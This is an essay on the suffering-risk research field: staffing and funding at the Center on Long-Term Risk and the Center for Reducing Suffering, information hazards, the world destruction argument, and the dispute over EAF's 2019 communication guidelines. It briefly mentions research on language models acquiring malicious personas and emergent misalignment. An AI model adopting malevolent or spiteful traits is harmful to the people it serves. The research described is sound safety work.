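By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had settled on two research agendas, malicious personas and safe Pareto improvements. A smaller line of research, called strategic readiness, covers when the resulting proposals would help and when they might backfire. CLR had planned to hire three researchers in 2025, but its annual review mentions only one, Daniel Tan, who came from that summer's fellowship. CLR also cut community building to the essentials because so many staff had left. It then asked donors for $400,000, partly to hire two to four researchers and a community coordinator.

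The first half of 2026 went better. The persona team contributed to five publications and supervised 15 people through SPAR, an AI safety mentoring program. The summer fellowship doubled in size, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began taking on research affiliates, who work independently on s-risks, including topics outside its two agendas. But Tan went on sabbatical in May to work with another alignment team, and the move may become permanent. The SPI agenda is also still short of people, so CLR set up a separate course on it. Only one of the eight summer fellows is working on SPI, compared with six on personas.

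### Recruiting for values or for skills

Taylor's departure is a reason to recruit people who already give suffering special priority. Someone who doesn't may do excellent work for a few years and then find a cause they consider more important. People who care mostly about suffering have fewer alternative causes. They are also more likely to ask whether an interesting experiment is relevant to s-risks.

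Clifton's departure shows the limits of this reasoning. For six years he had regarded s-risk reduction as the most important thing in the world, then left because of an argument about evidence. Shared values may keep people committed to reducing suffering, but they don't guarantee that people will keep thinking s-risk research is the way to do it.

Gloor argued for recruiting more widely in a 2023 appeal to alignment researchers. He pointed out that the first people to study s-risks chose the topic because so much suffering was at stake, rather than because they had found a promising way to help, and there was no particular reason to expect them to have the right skills. Many of the most promising safeguards depend on how developers design and train powerful AI systems, which alignment researchers understand better. Gloor was mainly addressing those who like to think about overall strategy,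 and he wanted them to spend some time looking for ways to reduce s-risks. He didn't think they had to adopt a suffering-focused view first.

The weakness of this proposal is that a secondary interest is easy to drop. An alignment researcher with a deadline will probably finish the work their employer wants and leave s-risks for later. Gloor says that whether people should take up his suggestion depends partly on their motivation and the value of their other work.

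CLR now recruits in both ways. Its SPI course is open to people from fields such as game theory, economics and philosophy who have never read its research, and it uses the course to look for future employees. This seems sensible as long as some people strongly committed to preventing s-risks choose the research questions, such as whether a model is spiteful. A programmer can test for spite without caring much about the distant future.

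### How large and how separate the field should be

A small field can choose its members carefully. 80,000 Hours thinks it is especially important for people to understand s-risks thoroughly before trying to achieve anything substantial, because so little is known about them. In 2025 CLR received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship but accepted only four people, so that each would get good mentoring.

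The drawback is slow growth. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had individual contact with over 150 people who might contribute, and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of the community. CLR expected growth to stay at this low rate without broader outreach. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is now trying broader outreach, with a Substack newsletter, regular meet-ups, plans for videos, and a book by Magnus Vinding on the personal challenges of trying to reduce suffering.

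A shortage of experienced supervisors may limit the field's growth more than a lack of interest does. CLR's persona team has four researchers and has taken on 15 mentees and six summer fellows in 2026. Taking on many more people would require more supervisors, and the field can't produce experienced ones quickly.

The field could also grow by merging into AI safety, which has far more people. CLR's greatest public success came from moving toward AI safety, when it collaborated on the original study of emergent misalignment, which researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere followed up. But CLR's 2022 essay series on conflict between AI systems got little engagement, even though it appeared on a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

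But a merged field might neglect the questions that only s-risk researchers ask. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to influence how it fails, for instance by making a misaligned AI less likely to be malicious. Most alignment researchers are trying to prevent the failure altogether. In its *Strategic Plan*, the Center for Reducing Suffering says its subject is neglected partly because existential risk and AI safety dominate long-term research. In 2022, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, wrote in support of CLR that "it's not like anybody else is even trying to do their job".

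CLR's recent history can be used to argue for or against merging. In early 2026, its persona research studied how to control which personality traits a model picks up from training, whether or not those traits had much to do with s-risks. CLR then decided to concentrate on malevolent traits. A critic could say that the research had drifted towards what interests AI safety researchers in general and needed correcting. A supporter could reply that CLR developed its methods on easier cases first.

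CLR and CRS have come to roughly divide the work, with CLR working within AI safety and CRS studying ethics and s-risks more broadly. This gives the field some protection, because CRS doesn't depend on AI companies finding its questions useful.

### Spreading values without starting a contest

CRS also tries to persuade people that reducing suffering should come first. If AI locks in the values of whoever is in charge, it matters whether those people care about farmed animals and digital minds. CRS notes that it is often hard to win support for measures that help beings who can't speak for themselves.

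DiGiovanni warned that people with other values might campaign in response. Suppose each side's influence equals its share of the money spent on persuasion. If suffering-focused advocates spend $1 million and their rivals spend $9 million, the advocates have 10% of the influence. If the advocates double their spending, their share rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. But if the rivals then double theirs to $18 million, the advocates' share falls back to 10%, and the two sides have spent an extra $10 million without changing either side's influence.

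For now, an organization with a $200,000 budget and a 60-person discussion course is unlikely to provoke the rivals into a countercampaign, so the problem would become serious only if the advocates succeeded. The model also treats persuasion as a fight over a fixed prize. This fits advertising for two political parties better than it fits a seminar, where people may hear an argument for the first time and end up better informed, whichever side they take.

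The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is more reserved. In *About us*, it describes reducing involuntary suffering as its main ethical focus, but places this within "commonsensical value pluralism" and hopes that careful ethical reflection will guide the future. Someone with an upside-focused view could support most of that. But such restraint does little for beings whom most people overlook if the important decisions are made before much reflection has happened.

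Advocates on both sides could also look for a deal like the one between donors to rival gun charities, and spend their money on something both value. Research into which AI systems can suffer is an obvious candidate, since people who hope to create happy digital minds need it as much as people who fear creating miserable ones.

### Acting now or preparing to act

Researchers who understand little about future AI systems may do harm by intervening early. For this reason, CLR works on strategic readiness, which includes trying to identify real-world developments that would show it was time to act. Gloor also thought in 2023 that it might be too early to design specific safeguards, and that researchers might do better to watch for the right moment. Part of the work may also become easier with time. CLR hopes AI assistants will eventually make substantial progress on its conceptual questions,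 and is building a test of how well models reason about SPIs.

Waiting is risky because AI companies may make the important choices before the field is ready. Whether training newcomers is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much time is left.

The summer fellowship gives some idea of what training achieves. Of the 57 people who took part from 2020 to 2025, at least nine, or about one in six, later joined CLR's staff, including Cook, Taylor and DiGiovanni. Other fellows went to organizations such as the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a fellow in 2022, has since written about SPIs with Oesterheld and is mentoring the 2026 fellow who works on them.

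Suppose a researcher gives up a year of their own work to train two people, each with a one-in-six chance of joining the field. On average, this adds a third of a researcher. If T is the number of years left in which research can make a difference, training provides (T − 1) × 4/3 years of work, compared with T years without training. These are equal when T is 4, so training is worthwhile only if more than four years are left. If training takes only three months of the researcher's time, the break-even point falls to one year.

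The one-in-six figure leaves out the fellows who went elsewhere, some of whom may reduce s-risks in their new jobs. People with other values gain from their work too. The figure could also overstate the fellowship's effect, because selective programs attract people who are already interested, and some of those who joined CLR might have done so anyway.

### The weak points of a small field

A single funding shock can set a small field back by years. At the end of 2022, a shortfall forced CLR to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%. Staff took voluntary pay cuts, but even with these savings CLR had only enough money for six months. CRS doesn't rely on large institutions, but in late 2025 its reserves of $75,000 would have covered about four and a half months of its planned 2026 budget.

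Losing one or two people can do as much damage. When one staff member left in the summer of 2022, CLR had to postpone security improvements, a policy review and some visa matters. Of the three conceptual researchers who remained after Clifton stepped down, only DiGiovanni is still there, and he leads the SPI agenda. If he left, CLR would probably struggle to continue that work.

Many of the same people also hold several roles in the field. Tobias Baumann, who co-founded CRS, is a trustee of CLR, as are Clifton and Taylor. Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR, now advises it, and co-founded Macroscopic Ventures, one of CLR's funders. When the people who do the research, oversee it and pay for it have known one another for years, they may all miss the same mistake. This doesn't imply that anyone has behaved badly, and people who have left can be useful critics, as Clifton's public explanation shows.

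Gloor identified one such mistake. S-risk researchers started from a class of terrible outcomes and then looked for ways they could happen. Anyone who searches like this will find some, and the scenarios that look worst will tend to be those whose likelihood or severity the researchers have overestimated. Researchers who didn't start with the same worry would be better placed to notice this.

Outsiders have seen only part of the work, however. CLR acknowledged in 2022 that it had not shared a significant majority of that year's research with its intended audience, and much of its research on strategic readiness is still private. Some of this work is unfinished and some is withheld out of caution, but either way fewer people can check it for errors. The newer research is more open. Other laboratories have scrutinized Betley and colleagues' study extensively, and people from outside CLR criticized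 its SPI proposals at the February 2026 workshop. They wanted clearer concepts and tests for behavior that is unambiguously bad, and CLR changed its agenda in response.

Even with more openness, it would be hard to know whether the field is succeeding. Nobody can observe an s-risk that didn't happen, and CRS names the lack of reliable feedback as one reason so few people try to influence the long-term future. Donors have to judge by substitutes, such as publications and expert opinions. CLR's 2022 appeal included several endorsements, which CLR selected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former lead researcher there, wrote that it did the best thinking on s-risks and AI cooperation anywhere. Soares was less enthusiastic; he thought CLR occasionally made a little progress that he could recognize, and wished it would spend less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends.

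The clearest sign of influence so far is inoculation prompting, which CLR helped develop and Anthropic also found effective. But some of Anthropic's work happened at the same time, so the company might have discovered the technique without CLR.

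## Speaking about the worst outcomes without doing harm

People who publicize s-risks can do harm even if everything they write is true. A reader might conclude that humanity should die out, or might take drastic action based on a rough calculation. An extortionist might learn how to make worse threats. Researchers can also harm themselves by thinking about extreme suffering every day. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran FRI until both became CLR, asked people to write more carefully to limit some of these dangers. Critics thought this restraint did harm too, because it discouraged an unpopular moral view.

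### From "suffering matters most" to killing everyone

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is the world destruction argument. A negative utilitarian who counts only suffering must think that no world is better than an empty one, because nobody in it suffers. If she could kill everyone painlessly, her theory would require her to do it. Almost everyone thinks a theory with that implication must be wrong.

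In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replied that people who make this objection often accept traditional utilitarianism, which has a similar implication. Suppose each of 8 billion people has 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The total is 8 billion × (30 − 10) = 160 billion, so a traditional utilitarian would oppose emptying the world. But suppose someone could painlessly kill these people and create 8 billion others with a balance of 25 units each. The total would rise to 200 billion, so under her theory she should replace everyone.

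Knutsson claims that the two objections are about equally strong, not that the replacement objection refutes traditional utilitarianism. Anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of world destruction therefore has to explain why replacement is less of a problem. One possible explanation is that a replaced world still contains happy beings, while a destroyed one contains nothing of value, but the people who die lose just as much in both cases. Some utilitarians accept replacement. Knutsson quotes the classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks humans should give way if suitable successors could really take their place.

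The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, so they do little to decide between the two. He looked for new counterexamples that affect only the negative version. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that these also have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and that the counterparts are worse.

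People can give suffering priority without facing either objection. "Suffering matters most" is a claim about which outcomes are better. It would justify mass killing only if people may do anything that produces a better outcome, and most people deny this. They think a doctor must not kill a healthy patient to give her organs to five others, even if nobody would find out.

Other philosophers have changed the theory. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid implying a duty to end all sentient life. A commentary, *On Matti Häyry’s Exit Duty Generator*, points out that if people suffer from knowing that negative utilitarianism has serious advocates, the theory may imply that those advocates should stop promoting it.

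### The rule against increasing extinction risk

Gloor's 2018 rule that downside-focused altruists should not make extinction more likely applies whichever of these theories they hold. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for it.

The simplest reason not to try to prevent s-risks by causing human extinction is that violence against innocent people is wrong. An attempt would also very likely fail or backfire. If survivors rebuilt a harsher civilization, as Gloor feared, the attempt could cause enormous suffering without preventing any. It would also make cooperation harder, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. If AI researchers came to see people worried about s-risks as a danger, they would exclude those people from the work that could prevent s-risks.

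The moral reason is the most important because the others depend on predictions. Someone convinced that his plan couldn't fail would ignore the warning about backfiring, and someone acting in secret might not care about reputation. If people reconsider a rule every time they are tempted to break it, it won't restrain those most likely to miscalculate.

The rule doesn't require anyone to work on preventing extinction. When a reader asked the Effective Altruism Foundation whether it would discourage people from arguing that altruists have better priorities than preventing extinction, it replied that such arguments seemed fine. It was more wary of advocacy of voluntary extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing.

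### People who trust a crude model

Vollmer and colleagues worried most about people who hold three beliefs at once.

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. One should always maximize expected value as one sees it, even against common sense and the views of most other people.
3. One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

They consider the third belief a core idea of effective altruism and didn't want to discourage it in general. They already discouraged the second, but feared that some readers would hold it anyway, so they asked writers to promote the first less.

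Suppose 10,000 people read about s-risks, of whom 20% expect a bad future, 5% are naive maximizers and 30% take their ideas unusually literally. These figures are invented. If the traits are independent, 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 30 people have all three. Halving the number of pessimists would reduce this to 15, and so would halving the number of naive maximizers. Having fewer naive maximizers also protects against optimists who would do anything for a wonderful future, and it doesn't require anyone to keep quiet about a forecast.

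Even careful people can be dangerous if any one of them can act alone. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that some irreversible act would do good, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. One remedy is not to act unless other well-informed people agree, especially when the case for acting rests on guesses as uncertain as Gloor's about extinction.

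Beckstead (2019), *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, is a companion to EAF's guidelines for people who mainly want humanity to survive and flourish. Nick Beckstead worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism. Both documents exclude from the community anyone who commits or advocates clear, severe and violent breaches of ordinary morality, even for a good cause. This rule covers robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a charity but not lying to a charity's donors, which involves no violence, although Beckstead also considers many such acts wrong. The rule's narrowness makes it easier to apply, but a naive maximizer could do a lot of damage through fraud without breaking it.

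### Details that could help someone make threats

An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information, for example because it helps someone cause harm. Research on threats can create this danger. The Effective Altruism Foundation thought threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. A paper that explains why extortion sometimes succeeds can help people prevent it, but a ranking of the threats that would hurt particular targets most would mainly help extortionists.

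Vollmer and colleagues dealt mainly with texts that might lead someone to consider causing extinction. They thought a text was especially risky if it praised the idea, drew attention to it as an option or suggested methods. They advised writers to reconsider publishing a text if its central point was risky in this way, and suggested that researchers share sensitive drafts with each other and keep them off the public internet.

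When research circulates privately, fewer people can find its errors, and the documents may not stay private. Private circulation can also defeat the purpose of the research, since a surrogate goal protects an AI only if the threatener knows about it. Researchers could therefore publish how threats work in general and how to defend against them, but restrict details that readers don't need in order to check the argument.

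Detailed accounts of cruelty could also make language models trained on them more likely to adopt malicious personas. One more essay would probably have no noticeable effect, but writers can usually leave out the worst details without weakening their case.

### The strain on researchers

Vollmer and colleagues advised writers to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where essential, and to put them in context. They feared that such descriptions could lead to rash decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely the outcomes are. They gave the same advice about vivid descriptions of dystopias.

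Researchers risk the same distortion. After imagining a torture scenario a hundred times, they may feel it is likely even though they have learned nothing about its probability. Content moderators and war crimes investigators can develop symptoms of trauma from the material they review. Most s-risk researchers work with models and imagined cases, so they may be at less risk, but the evidence about them is largely anecdotal.

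They may also feel isolated. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* suggests expressing such views could damage a person's social life and career. Knutsson wrote that he took some safety precautions because he feared someone might see him as an obstacle to a wonderful future. He added that he wasn't worried about any of the people he named and still lived a normal life.

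Enormous stakes can make rest seem selfish, which is naive maximizing applied to oneself. At 50 weeks a year, someone who works 80 hours a week and burns out after two years contributes 8,000 hours, while someone who works 40 hours a week for 20 years contributes 40,000. Research groups can encourage a sustainable pace by letting people avoid graphic material, giving them some projects with quicker results, and not treating exhaustion as a sign of commitment. These measures are common sense and take little effort.

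### Choosing words

People know the word "dystopia" from novels such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so they understand that it involves oppression. But the word can make a danger sound like fiction, and it poorly describes an s-risk in a mostly happy civilization.

"S-risk" has a definition and parallels "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, but newcomers need an explanation because the abbreviation hides the word "suffering". In 2019 Vollmer and colleagues also planned to narrow the definition to the outcomes with the highest expected badness, comparing this to how the definition of existential risk excludes small losses.

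The phrase "worst-case outcomes" appeals to people with almost any moral view, but many of them will assume it means extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* avoided this misunderstanding by saying that CLR worked on worst-case risks from advanced AI "in order to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering", so donors who read the whole sentence know what their money is for.

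Vollmer and colleagues suggested that people writing about present-day suffering could talk about "quality of life" or say that everyone agrees suffering is bad, without mentioning suffering-focused views. This is reasonable in an article about pain relief, where those views make little difference to the advice, but it would be misleading in an appeal for work that only makes sense if suffering has special priority.

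### What the 2019 guidelines asked of each side

The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote the first draft of its guidelines in March 2019. According to the Foundation, people worried about s-risks and people worried about extinction had hardly worked together until 2018, although many in both groups cared about AI. The two sets of guidelines were meant to help them cooperate.

| Subject | What EAF asked of suffering-focused writers | What Beckstead asked of writers on existential risk |
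|---|---|---|
| The long-term future | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, preferably without mentioning how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering |
| Disagreement | Include some of the best arguments against your view and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept them | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that future lives will be good on average |
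| Priorities | Consider mentioning work on extinction and on flourishing futures | Consider mentioning work other than preventing extinction and, where appropriate, ways to reduce astronomical harms |
| Extremism | Avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction | Mention moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse |
| Conflicts with honesty | Side with honesty | Side with the truth |

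EAF's advice covered all public communication, from social media to scholarly publications. Beckstead listed endorsements from five organizations, including 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, and from Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman. Beckstead advised writers to discuss ways of reducing astronomical harms only if they felt comfortable doing so, had a receptive audience and followed EAF's guidelines.

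### The grant, and what became of the guidelines

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to EAF of $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. EAF's budget for 2020 was $994,000, so the grant was worth about half that amount per year.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant on a public page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*. It had felt ambivalent about the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) because it believed that speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches with more emphasis on goals that different value systems share. EAF expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. Both organizations linked the money to a more cooperative approach, but their statements don't show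 that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant.

EAF at first shared the guidelines privately. It published them in December 2019, two months after Knutsson had publicly criticized them, and admitted that it should have published them sooner and should have asked for feedback more systematically. It planned to reassess them at the end of 2020, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) postponed this by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, CLR then extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff.

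### Knutsson's criticism and the replies

In July 2019, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, sent both documents to Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm who had worked for FRI. Knutsson quotes a message in which Torges wrote that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He understood EAF's guidelines to be binding on people it employed or funded. By his account, he was told in effect that he could probably get funding if he followed them, and he gathered from an EAF manager that the grant might not have gone ahead without them.

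Knutsson also describes attempts to influence particular texts. After a journal had accepted his paper on world destruction, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. According to Knutsson, Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other director, told him that he might have discouraged a forum post about the paper's argument if the post had used the phrase "world destruction".

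These are Knutsson's allegations, and he doesn't claim to have conclusive evidence for all of them. He thinks Torges meant well. Knutsson reports that when he asked Open Philanthropy whether it had tied the grant to the guidelines, it had nothing to add to its public page, and that EAF told him it couldn't share more information and later that it didn't want to discuss the matter with him. Their refusals left his question unanswered, but they don't prove there was a secret condition.

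Knutsson also doubts that fear of violence was the only motive, because the philosophers who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines had promoted views that might justify killing everyone to replace them. His argument has some force whatever their motives were. If dangerous implications are a reason for restraint, it should apply to optimistic theories too. Beckstead's guidelines partly meet this objection, since he also warned his own side about naive consequentialism and unilateral action.

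A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) review for 2019 thought the exchange was lopsided. In their view, writers on existential risk give up little by mentioning s-risks, since nearly everyone already agrees these are bad, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values. EAF replied that both sides had to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people. The commenter accepted that the arrangement might be fair overall, but still thought that Beckstead wanted his side to discuss the other side's practical worries, while EAF wanted its side to discuss objections to its moral views.

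The suffering-focused side got something in return. In May 2019, 21 researchers from leading AI laboratories and institutes attended an EAF workshop on preventing bad outcomes from AI. Torges told Knutsson that Beckstead had invited several people to EAF's retreat that month, and that EAF had been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours articles and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

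### Telling fair restraint from silencing

Suppose the roles were reversed, and a suffering-focused donor gave $1 million to an institute that studies flourishing futures, which then asked philosophers to avoid writing that the future will probably be good. People who would object to this need to explain why the 2019 arrangement was different. They could argue that pessimism is more likely to inspire an attack on humanity, but that is a claim about readers' behavior, and EAF knew of no cases of wrongful aggression when it wrote the guidelines.

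Some of the requests pass this test easily. Asking writers to leave out methods of mass killing is fair to everyone, because nobody needs to describe them to defend a moral view. Asking writers not to mention that the future may be bad overall is harder to justify, because people's priorities depend on that conclusion. The instruction to put honesty first offers only limited protection, since a writer who never raises the subject can follow the request without lying.

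It also matters whether people can refuse to follow a norm. A norm among equals is cooperative if those who reject it lose only the goodwill of the people they offend. If they would lose their salaries or grants, a minority with few funders may follow it without agreeing.

Several kinds of evidence would show which description fits better.

- Early drafts and correspondence between EAF and Open Philanthropy would show who asked for what, and whether the grant depended on it. Knutsson suspects that EAF softened its wording after he complained, but EAF wouldn't give him the July version.
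- Grant records could show whether applicants who rejected the guidelines did worse than similar applicants who followed them.
- A comparison of publications before and after 2019 could show whether both sides changed. Fair cooperation should have led writers on existential risk to discuss s-risks more often. If they didn't, and pessimistic papers became rarer, the minority made most of the sacrifice.
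- An anonymous survey could ask suffering-focused researchers what they had decided not to publish, and why. It would have to separate the effect of the guidelines from the general unpopularity of such views.

CLR could also publish its own assessment of the guidelines, if it completed one. Pessimistic views didn't disappear from public writing. Knutsson's paper came out in August 2019, and the Center for Reducing Suffering has openly promoted suffering-focused ethics since 2020. But we can't tell from these examples how many people stopped writing about such views.
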